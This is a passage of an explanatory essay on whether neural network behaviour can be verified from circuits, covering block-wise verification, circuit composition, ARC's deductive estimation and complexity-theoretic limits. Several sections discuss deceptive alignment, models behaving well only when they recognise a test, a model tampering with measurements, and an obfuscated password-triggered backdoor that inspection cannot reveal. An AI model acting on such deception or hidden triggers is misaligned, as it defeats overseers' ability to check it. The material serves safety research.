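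Under the plan, the first box covers every way of replacing words in the sentence with synonyms. For each block (an attention layer and an MLP layer), a verifier calculates a region that is certain to contain all the block's outputs, then checks whether that region lies inside the box assumed for the next block. Suppose the next box allows one number in the stream to range from −1 to 1. If the verifier proves that the number stays between −0.8 and 0.9, that number passes. If it can only prove a range of −1.2 to 0.9, the check fails, even if no actual paraphrase takes the number below −0.7. When every region fits inside the next box and every replacement network stays close to the original within its own box, the replacements are faithful throughout the model for all those versions of the sentence.

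A whole language model may be too large for a verifier to handle in one query, and regions that a verifier pushes through many layers often become too loose to be informative. Splitting the model into blocks avoids both problems. The comparisons took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and block on a laptop.

The plan doesn't work yet because the boxes don't fit. For the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff report that the box they used is about five times too small. They suggest four remedies: giving the verifier more time to tighten its regions, enlarging the next box, retraining blocks so their outputs vary less, and shrinking later boxes to carry any improvement forward.

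Enlarging the boxes seems to make the proved error bounds much larger. A separate experiment at the same layer allowed every number in the stream to change by the same amount. Raising that amount from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the median proved error from about 320 to 51,200 for the standard autoencoder, and from about 95 to 18,100 for one retrained to be easier to verify. Both bounds grew more than 150-fold, but the figures don't carry over directly to boxes built from paraphrases, which aren't uniform.

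Retraining seems more promising, since it kept the autoencoders' errors small even in GPT-2's later layers, where they are normally largest. But that retraining changed the replacement networks, while fitting the boxes together depends on the model's own blocks. A developer could retrain those blocks too, but the guarantee would then apply to the retrained model.

Even if the plan succeeded, the second condition would remain open. The plan compares each replacement with its block on activations that the original model produces. To draw conclusions about the model from running all the replacements in sequence, one would also have to bound how the errors of early replacements grow in later ones.

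### Do circuits for subtasks combine?

Other researchers have approached the question experimentally, by finding circuits for simple tasks and putting them together. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million weights to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols. Five of them do the following to the string A B C D:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
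| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, they searched for a circuit, a small set of neurons that could perform the operation while every other neuron was held at its average activation. They then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either one.

Some combined circuits could do tasks that neither circuit could do alone. The repeat and reverse circuits can't echo a string separately, but together they did so correctly 78% of the time. The swap and reverse circuits together reached 33% on the shift task. These results are some evidence that the model reuses its parts, but nobody could have deduced them from what each circuit does by itself. For example, reversing A B C D and then repeating it gives D C B A D C B A, which is not an echo. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second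 circuit moves the first circuit's activations towards a state in which the model can do one of its other tasks. They had trained the full model to echo strings, so the combined circuit may simply contain enough of that model to do it.

Combining circuits also damaged abilities they already had. The reverse circuit reverses strings with 96% accuracy on its own, but with only 45% accuracy once the swap circuit is added. The statement "this circuit reverses strings" was true while all the other neurons stayed at their averages, but it no longer applies when the swap circuit's neurons change what the reverse circuit receives. The same problem arises whenever researchers test a circuit in isolation and then make a claim about the full model, where all the other neurons are active.

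*CircuitTree* (2026) notes that earlier work combined only a pair or a handful of circuits and mostly checked whether they could still do their original tasks. In one such experiment, two circuits from GPT-2 largely could. *CircuitTree* goes further and tries to build a classifier for English syllables from circuits for single speech sounds, taken from a classifier based on HuBERT, a speech model. Good test results would show that the circuits are reusable, but would not make it possible to infer how a combination behaves from statements about its parts.

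### A theory of composition

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to define when explanations of a model's parts also explain the whole. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect and combine. They describe a model as having a syntax, which is a diagram of its parts and the wiring between them, and a semantics, which is the function each part computes. An interpretation gives each part a description that people can understand. The description based on the part's place in the diagram must match the one based on what the part computes. A part called a "curve detector" because of its place in the diagram would fail this requirement if it responded to corners.

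A description can be true but useless, like "a mathematical function", which is true of every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require each description to contain enough detail to reconstruct what the part computes, within some tolerance. They argue that anyone who can reconstruct every part can necessarily recover the behaviour of the whole by following the diagram.

True statements about the parts add up to a true statement about the whole if the reconstructions are exact. If one part doubles its input and the next adds 3, the whole computes 2x + 3. But a tolerance for each part isn't enough. Suppose the description of the first part is wrong by 0.01, and the second part, which we describe perfectly, multiplies its input by 1,000. Both descriptions are within a tolerance of 0.01, but the description of the whole is wrong by 10. The definition therefore also needs to limit how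 much each part can amplify errors in its input. It also lets researchers measure the tolerance on typical data alone. A slightly wrong reconstruction of one part may then give the next part an input on which nobody has compared that part with its description.

The theory is more useful on the choice of parts. Gauderis and colleagues argue that if researchers divide a model in the wrong places, even perfect descriptions of the parts won't add up to an explanation. Layer boundaries aren't necessarily the right places, because some circuits span several layers and the same computation can often be spread over more layers or fewer. Smaller parts are easier to describe but need a larger wiring diagram, and if it becomes too large, nobody can work through all the interactions. A proof's validity doesn't depend on the division in this way. One could state exactly what every neuron does and combine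 the statements without error, but the result would restate the network's computation without shortening it.

### Harmless parts that work together

Even exact statements about parts may leave out what matters most about the whole. For example, an assistant might have one circuit that copies a password from earlier in the conversation to fill in a form, and another that inserts copied text into web addresses to look things up. Each circuit is useful and harmless by itself, but together they could send the password to a stranger's website.

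The objection is a good reason not to infer that a model is harmless from the harmlessness of its parts, but it doesn't rule out every inference from parts to whole. Knowing that a part is harmless on its own doesn't tell us what it does with inputs from other parts. If we instead state which outputs each part produces from which inputs, we can combine those statements, and doing so would reveal the leak. The difficulty is the number of interactions to consider, since a hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

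Mike Winer of ARC raises the objection in connection with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. In his view, deception, like all thinking, depends on how the components interact. He therefore calls it "extremely bad" to examine neurons one at a time and rule out deception because no single neuron can be deceptive. The pieces must be both simple and unable to "conspire", or coordinate to produce a bad outcome.

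Winer suggests making this precise by looking for pieces that are both simple and independent. A neuron does something simple given the activations before it, but it is not independent, because its behaviour is correlated with that of other neurons and with its own behaviour on other inputs.

Independence here refers to what a clever observer with limited computing power would guess, not to randomness, because a trained network's weights are fixed. The trillionth digit of π is fixed too, but someone who hasn't calculated it can only give a 50% chance that it's even, and learning an election result wouldn't change that guess. Winer also gives a mathematical example, in which each number with an even number of prime factors gets +1, each number with an odd number gets −1, and the task is to estimate the average over all numbers up to 2³⁰. A reasonable first guess is zero. Working out that 991,332,184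 gets −1 doesn't change our expectations about any other number, so the estimate moves only by that number's tiny share of the total. Someone who treated it as a representative sample would move their estimate to −1.

Many of ARC's methods add up terms that are uncorrelated in this sense. The lack of correlation is enough to calculate the typical size of the total error, but it doesn't rule out rare inputs on which all the errors go in the same direction. Suppose a network's inputs set ten switches on or off at random, and the network has 1,023 parts, each of which depends on a different group of switches. A part is wrong by +0.01 if an even number of the switches in its group are off, and by −0.01 if an odd number are. Knowing one part's error doesn't help predict any other single part's. For 1,023 of the 1,024 settings, the errors nearly cancel, with a total of −0.01. When all ten switches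 are on, every part is wrong by +0.01 and the total is 10.23. A few hundred random tests would probably miss that setting, and so would any analysis that considered the parts only in pairs.

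## Can deductive estimates do the work of proofs?

A proof about a large network has to allow for the possibility that all its small errors add up in the same direction, even if they almost never do. ARC's alternative is to keep reasoning from the weights but give up certainty. Its researchers look for a best estimate, which they can revise when they learn more about the network, rather than a bound that always holds.

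### The presumption of independence

Suppose a model produces a dangerous output only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for 1 input in 1,000. If the conditions are unrelated, the share of inputs for which all three hold is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

A tester would need about a billion runs to see one such output, but only a few tens of thousands to estimate how common each condition is by itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* makes the same point with conditions that each have a probability of one in a million. Together they have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, too low for any feasible amount of testing to detect.

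Multiplying the probabilities only works if the conditions are unrelated. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a million times the estimate. The same mistake can arise in a small logic circuit. Suppose the output is true when both inputs in the pair x₁, x₂ are true and both inputs in the pair x₂, x₃ are true, and each input is true half the time. Each pair is true a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as unrelated gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the pairs share x₂ and the output is true exactly when all three inputs are. Anyone who notices the shared input can correct the estimate.

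In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu named this way of reasoning the presumption of independence. Mathematicians use it for statements they can't prove. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is the obvious guess if we treat the digits as random.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof about a large network has to deal with every way in which its parts might interact, and that it is generally very hard to prove that something has no structure. In InceptionV1, for example, an early curve detector excites a later one. To prove anything about the later unit from this connection, one would have to show that no "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network cancels the signal. Someone making an estimate can assume that there isn't one until somebody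 finds it.

Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, made a deductive estimate of the accuracy of the transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the results are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds are. However, unlike a proved lower bound, the estimate might be too high, so it can't replace the bound for anyone who needs to rule out a lower accuracy.

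### Carrying statistics through a network

For a network, the quantity of interest is usually the average output over some distribution of inputs. With a single ReLU unit and an input x drawn from a standard bell curve, calculus gives the answer directly:

average of ReLU(x) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

An average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.058, and reducing the error to 0.001 would take around 340,000 samples.

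The next layer is harder to estimate. Let A = ReLU(x₁) and B = ReLU(x₂) for two independent inputs, and let a unit in the second layer compute ReLU(A − B). The difference A − B has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.83. If it followed a bell curve, the second unit's average would be 0.83 × 0.399, or about 0.33. The exact average is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28, so the estimate is roughly 17% too high. The error arises because A − B doesn't follow a bell curve. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative.

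If the second unit received 256 such activations, half added and half subtracted, their sum would be so close to a bell curve that the error would be only about 0.04%. This is the main reason the method suits wide networks.

For random networks, Wu and colleagues at ARC improve on the bell-curve approximation by tracking cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. One can calculate exactly how multiplying activations by a weight matrix changes their cumulants. The algorithm replaces each ReLU with a polynomial approximation and ignores most cumulants above a chosen order K. A higher K usually gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

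The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this as alternating between "deduction", which does one step of the computation exactly, and "projection", which simplifies the result before it becomes too complex to handle. ARC has used the same pattern for several other problems, such as estimating how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula.

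### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC settled on random sampling as the standard a deductive estimate has to match. The average-case form of its conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over random weights.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that any difference too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a rough calculation predicts that a logic circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. It takes about 10,000 samples to detect the difference. One possible cause is that gates share inputs, as in the circuit with x₂. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Once we know which bits matter, we can get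 the exact answer by running those 1,024 cases, which takes about a tenth of the computation that sampling does.

The full principle covers networks with any weights, including trained ones. The estimator then also receives an explanation of the network's structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights. The explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. If c is the question and x the random input, the estimates have to satisfy

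average over c of (estimate − true average over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the output's variance over x

The right-hand side is the squared error we would expect from 1/ε² samples, and the estimator can use only about as much computation as running those samples would take.

ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Mike Winer's working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network reads n bits and a structural analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the network's structure connects those 100 inputs to the others. This would be far too cautious for most networks, but it is sensible for a model that might behave well only when it recognises a test.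 If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimate can rise once somebody supplies it.

Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the general principle. Researchers can still test it on particular kinds of network, because they can measure errors and computation. Whether a winning method counts as mechanistic depends partly on ARC's judgement, although ARC's Winer explicitly allows choosing at random which inputs to check.

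### Results for networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues proved a version of the principle for networks with a fixed number of layers. Their theorem assumes that the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the width, and the inputs from a standard normal distribution. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², sampling takes time of order n²/ε², while the best deductive algorithm takes time of order n/ε². The speed-up holds if ε² is at most of order 1/n². Ignoring constant factors, a deductive estimate for a network 256 units wide would match the accuracy of about 65,000 samples in the time it takes to run 256.

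The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect they can extend it. They tested their methods on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. At a width of 256, their best methods outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, these methods began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4.

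The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. To test these, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, their estimates were typically off by less than 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. That many samples would have only about a 1% chance of including any such event.

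These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the deductive algorithms often run more slowly than sampling. ARC attributes this to not having seriously tried to optimise its code. The theorem is also about the average error over all random networks, so it guarantees nothing about any particular network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited others to improve on its methods, which it says break down as networks get deeper. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes and allows any technique, although ARC strongly expects the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

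The published entries from the first phase, which used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, don't support this. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of them, propagating only averages and variances gave squared errors about 40 times as large as those from plain sampling. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. The best published entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs, and several teams used deductive estimates only in a supporting role, such as identifying units that are almost always off. But the leading entries on the public scoreboard had errors roughly 100 times lower, and their teams published nothing about their methods.

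These networks were also unusually deep for their width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. In the first phase, L/n was 1/8. The second phase used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, so L/n was 1/64. With K = 3, the conjectured limit is 512 times lower than in the first phase. At least one competitive entry in the second phase did propagate third-order cumulants, along with a simplified version of the fourth.

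### What training changes

In a wide random network, low-order cumulants contain most of the information that matters. Training can change this. Suppose, for example, that a and b are each +1 or −1, independently and at random, and a later unit computes c = a × b. Then a × b × c is always +1. But all three average zero and no two are correlated, so an estimate based on averages and pairwise correlations treats them as independent and predicts that the product will be −1 half the time. A third-order cumulant would reveal the error, but the same construction with ten quantities requires a tenth-order cumulant, and a large network has too many of those to track.

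An estimator for trained networks therefore needs a way to select which high-order cumulants to track. ARC compares the task to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each training step is the inductive step. The idea is to update the explanation at every step as new structure appears, but ARC hasn't worked out how to do this. One proposal is to describe the trained weights as a typical random draw from some more structured distribution, though ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated.

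By late 2025, ARC had a partial method for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. But ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on M(16,10), which has just 432 weights. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that in earlier work on small language models, methods using a model's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. Sampling that favours inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still.

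### Counting surprise

An estimate can be accurate without explaining much, so ARC also uses surprise accounting, which adds up the bits of surprise in an explanation and in whatever it leaves unexplained.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. An explanation that notes the last gate is an OR uses one bit, since the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

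A much better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so the last gate always receives one TRUE and one FALSE. Showing this takes 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates and leaves nothing unexplained, for a total of 23 bits.

For M(2,2), the ten-weight network, ARC's total of about 40 bits breaks down as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
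| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four hidden-to-hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of two coefficients is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in both middle regions | 22 |

Rewriting the network in standard form adds no surprise, because the same rewriting works for any weights. The remaining surprise is close to zero, because the calculation gives the error rate almost exactly.

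ARC has to assume that at least 40 bits of optimisation went into selecting the network to call this a full understanding, but it hasn't measured that optimisation. The only firm limit it gives is the amount of information in the weights, which is an upper limit and so can't show that the optimisation reached 40 bits.

The method does give researchers a reason to stop looking for simpler explanations. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a lookup table may be the explanation with the lowest total, in which case there is no deeper explanation to find.

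### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it hopes to produce for large models. It says an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and an algorithm would read it and calculate the estimate. ARC calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability". Olah and colleagues hoped that people could settle a disputed claim by examining the circuit, but with ARC's approach they would have to trust the algorithm.

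The algorithm also doesn't have to check that the explanation is true, so under the matching sampling principle, a false explanation can lead to a false estimate. In the proofs of accuracy bounds for networks that combine rearrangements, by contrast, a false explanation could weaken the guarantee but never make it false.

ARC defends this by pointing to a stricter version of the principle, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training and uses about as much computation as the training itself. The estimates must be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. ARC also argues that checking some true explanations would take a lot of computation. If a training process tried many random networks and kept the one with the most unusual average output, someone could learn this from a record of the process but perhaps not from the weights.

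This seems a reasonable way to get good estimates for most models, but accuracy averaged over many possible training runs is weaker than a guarantee about the one model that a company releases. Because the method also requires watching training, outsiders who have only the finished weights might not be able to produce an explanation.

### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical that its full plan would succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended Matolcsi's three critical posts to anyone who wanted to understand the objections.

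Matolcsi's biggest worry is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote those words together, and nothing in the weights explains why they did. We have to accept this as a brute fact when explaining the model. But if we can also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, the explanation is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can be accepted without explanation.

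A related problem is deciding how much to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search for the best explanation might go toward rediscovering Newton's theory and never address whether the model is deceptive. At the time, ARC planned to reward explanations for covering what matters, but Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to define such a reward.

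By 2026, ARC had changed its position and aimed to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, accepting brute facts only about data from an unknown source. For example, it no longer treats the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. ARC thinks it should be possible to deduce how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. When an explanation needs facts about the data, it should use the simplest ones available. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

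ARC also no longer thinks it has to decide in advance what is worth explaining. One explanation, about as long as the list of weights, should cover all the structure that training put into the model. The estimator can handle unstructured details by using more computation on whichever question somebody asks.

These replies make the plan clearer and easier to test, but ARC acknowledges that they also make it more ambitious. The distinction between simple and complicated facts seems to separate Matolcsi's two examples. Whether it would separate harder cases is unknown, because ARC has not yet produced an explanation of this kind for any trained network of realistic size, and it has put off most of the work on real-world data until it can explain purely computational systems.

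Matolcsi also raises an objection about models that use outside tools or other agents. We explain why shops have food on their shelves by saying that competent people have the job of putting it there. If we likewise explain a model's good results by saying that it is competent and aims to get them, we can't tell honest work from tampering with the measurements. ARC agrees that this is a danger when a model builds another AI system to do its work, and doesn't claim that its methods would guarantee the new system's safety.

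### Christiano's return

Christiano, who previously led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In an interview that year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He regards ARC's programme as a backup in case more conventional methods fail, and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

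He describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behaviour of a model with trillions of weights. He thinks this is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the model. He thinks this is less likely than not, but that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.

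## Can every claim about behaviour be reduced to circuit statements in principle?

Christiano's two bets separate whether an explanation exists from whether anyone can find it with reasonable effort. The same distinction applies to the fourth step of the 2020 argument, that people could break claims about behaviour down into statements about circuits. A reduction might exist but be too long to use, or it might be short but impossible to find. There might also be no reduction, because words like "deceive" can't be defined in terms of units and weights.

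### The reduction that always exists

Any formally specified claim can be reduced mechanically, by treating every unit as a circuit and writing down what it computes, for example "this unit outputs ReLU(0.3a − 1.2b + 0.1)". Together with the wiring, these statements determine the network's output for every input. If there are finitely many inputs, one can check the claim by going through them all. This condition holds for prompts of limited length, and for real-valued inputs on a computer, which can represent only finitely many real numbers.

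Every claim about behaviour can be reduced to circuit statements in principle, but the reduction is useless in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and someone who checked them all still wouldn't know why the claim was true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the strange paradox of the field. Researchers know every weight exactly and can change any activation, like a physicist who could see and move every particle, but they still don't understand the system.

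The same triviality affects circuits because the entire network always counts as a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. The useful question is therefore whether a short reduction exists, one that takes far less work than checking every input. The six regions of M(2,2) are a short reduction, since they cover infinitely many pairs of numbers. But a short reduction doesn't necessarily bring understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

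### Must a short proof exist?

If a model sometimes produces a certain output, running it on one input that leads to that output is always a short proof. A claim that the model never produces the output cannot be proved this way, and complexity theory suggests that some true claims of this kind have no short proof.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

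The standard example of a question in NP is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a logical formula true, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". A ReLU network can encode such a formula. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The unit

ReLU(b − a − c)

gives 1 if the example clause is false (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 0 otherwise. Give every clause a unit like this and let the network output 1 minus their sum. The output is 1 if all the clauses are true and at most 0 if any is false. For inputs between 0 and 1, one more unit per variable is enough to subtract a penalty that stops fractions from pushing the output above 0 when the formula has no solution. The claim "the output never exceeds 0" is then true exactly when no choice of true and false works.

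A verifier that quickly settled every such claim would also quickly solve 3-SAT, so P would equal NP. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is hard in this sense. The construction above shows that it is hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

It also implies that if every true "never" claim about a ReLU network had a proof of polynomial length, so would every true statement that a formula has no solution. NP would then equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most theorists doubt this too. If they are right, some true claims about networks have no short proof, either by reduction to circuit statements or by any other method.

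The quantities that researchers use to combine statements about parts can be just as hard to calculate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that calculating a network's Lipschitz constant, the most it can stretch a difference between inputs, is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard. The paper also shows that one version of the constant is easy to calculate for some networks, such as those whose output is a convex function of the input.

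### The cost of finding a small circuit

Adolfi and colleagues studied the search for circuits in networks made up of ordinary layers of units. One task is to find a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the whole network on one input when every other neuron is set to zero. This problem is NP-complete, and it remains hard when the network is shallow. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

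If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class believed to be harder still. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on a single input by running it, but checking it on all inputs means proving a "never" claim, that the circuit and the network never disagree. Researchers can translate the single-input problem into 3-SAT and use existing solvers, which are often fast on the formulas that come up in practice. The all-inputs problem has no such efficient translation unless two complexity classes that theorists think are different turn out to be the same.

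A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. Such circuits are easy to find for a single input. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and we remove them in some fixed order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at least one removal must change the output from right to wrong. We can find such a removal in about ten tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the remaining range. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, but hundreds of them may be superfluous.

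Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed results of automatic circuit discovery. The usual one-at-a-time search runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These resemble minimal circuits in some respects, which might be why they look convincing but fail stricter tests.

The smallest circuit is hard to find, which is a bigger obstacle to finding *the* explanation of a behaviour than to proving a guarantee about it. A proof can use any circuit, as long as we can bound how much it differs from the model.

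### From the worst case to trained networks

These are all worst-case results. If P and NP differ, they rule out a fast method that works on every network, but a method could still be fast on every network that anyone trains. The hard networks in the proofs have weights chosen to encode logical puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why training on text or photographs would produce such weights. The best verifiers succeed on some large image networks, which is consistent with this possibility.

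Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure of this kind, but say the evidence so far is against it, mainly because existing methods find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. These results are consistent with the problem being hard on real networks, but they would also be expected if the methods were poor or researchers were measuring faithfulness badly.

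The worst case applies more directly to capable models when a claim about a model depends on a hard mathematical question. Suppose a language model can reliably check short mathematical proofs, and consider the claim that no prompt of under 1,000 tokens gets it to confirm a proof of some statement S. If the model accepts every valid proof and no invalid ones, the claim is true exactly when S has no proof that fits in the prompt. Settling whether such a proof exists may be extremely hard, even if every circuit in the model is perfectly tidy. Safety claims need not be this hard, but some could be. For example, whether a model can ever help someone break a certain code depends partly on whether the code has a weakness.

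### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some results about networks assume more than that P and NP differ. Until October 2026, many relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ for some c > 0, where n is the number of variables. An OpenAI model then refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, its algorithm takes time of roughly

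2^(n·log log n/√(log n))

up to constant factors in the exponent. This eventually grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for any c > 0.

One can verify a ReLU network by going through its linear regions, as ARC did for M(2,2). A layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, but the maximum rises to about 19 trillion with ten. One of Froese and colleagues' main results was that, if ETH is true, no method does much better than this enumeration in the worst case. Their argument no longer works, although its conclusion may still be true.

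| Result about networks | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fast verifier handles every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Still widely believed |
| No fast method always finds a small enough circuit | P ≠ NP | Still widely believed |
| Some true "never" claims have no short proof | NP ≠ coNP | Still widely believed |
| Having few inputs doesn't make verification easy | FPT ≠ W[1] | Still open, but ETH no longer supports it |
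| Enumerating regions is close to the best possible method | ETH | The assumption is false |

FPT ≠ W[1] is the assumption that some problems stay difficult even when one quantity is small, here the number of inputs, d. If it is true, the result in the table rules out any verifier whose running time has a form like 2ᵈ times the square of the network's size. A verifier with that running time would take about ten million steps for ten inputs and a network of size 100, instead of trillions. ETH implies both this assumption and P ≠ NP, but neither implies ETH, so both could be true even if ETH is false.

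Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP, and the refutation of ETH seems to weaken only the first. The first is that many people have looked for fast algorithms without success. Those failures now seem weaker evidence, because AI systems overturned three widely believed hardness assumptions, including ETH, in about a month. The second is that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. This reason never applied to ETH, and the new algorithm doesn't weaken it. The algorithm gives nothing new for other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

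The refutation also makes no difference to anyone verifying a real network. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that could fit in a computer's memory. Theorists are already restating their results on weaker assumptions. Siam (2026) shows in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* that a substantially faster algorithm for a certain logical problem would give a 3-SAT algorithm faster than even the new ones. Froese and colleagues' result could perhaps be restated in a similar way, with a weaker lower bound.

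### Weights that hide their structure

Even when a claim has a short proof, that proof may be impossible to find from the finished weights. Indistinguishability obfuscation, for example, scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same length give the same output on every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled version came from. ARC reports that most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible for any algorithm, including one contained in a neural network.

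To see how this could defeat an inspection, take three programs and a function G that turns 128-bit passwords into 256-bit codes:

- Program A always answers safely.
- Program B answers safely unless someone enters a password whose code is y. Its maker chose y at random from all 256-bit codes. At most one code in 2¹²⁸ belongs to any password, so almost certainly nothing triggers B.
- Program C is the same as B, except that its maker first chose a password and then set y to that password's code.

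A and B behave identically, so nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. B and C differ only in y, which is random in B and a real password's code in C. If G is a good cryptographic function, nobody can tell these two kinds of y apart. So nobody can tell a scrambled A from a scrambled C, although C misbehaves for anyone who knows the password. No feasible study of the scrambled C's circuits would reveal that misbehaviour.

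The scrambled version of A nevertheless has a short safety proof. Whoever scrambled it can publish A and the random choices they made. Anyone can then repeat the scrambling, confirm that it produces the same program, and reason about A instead. Finding this proof requires a record of how the program was made.

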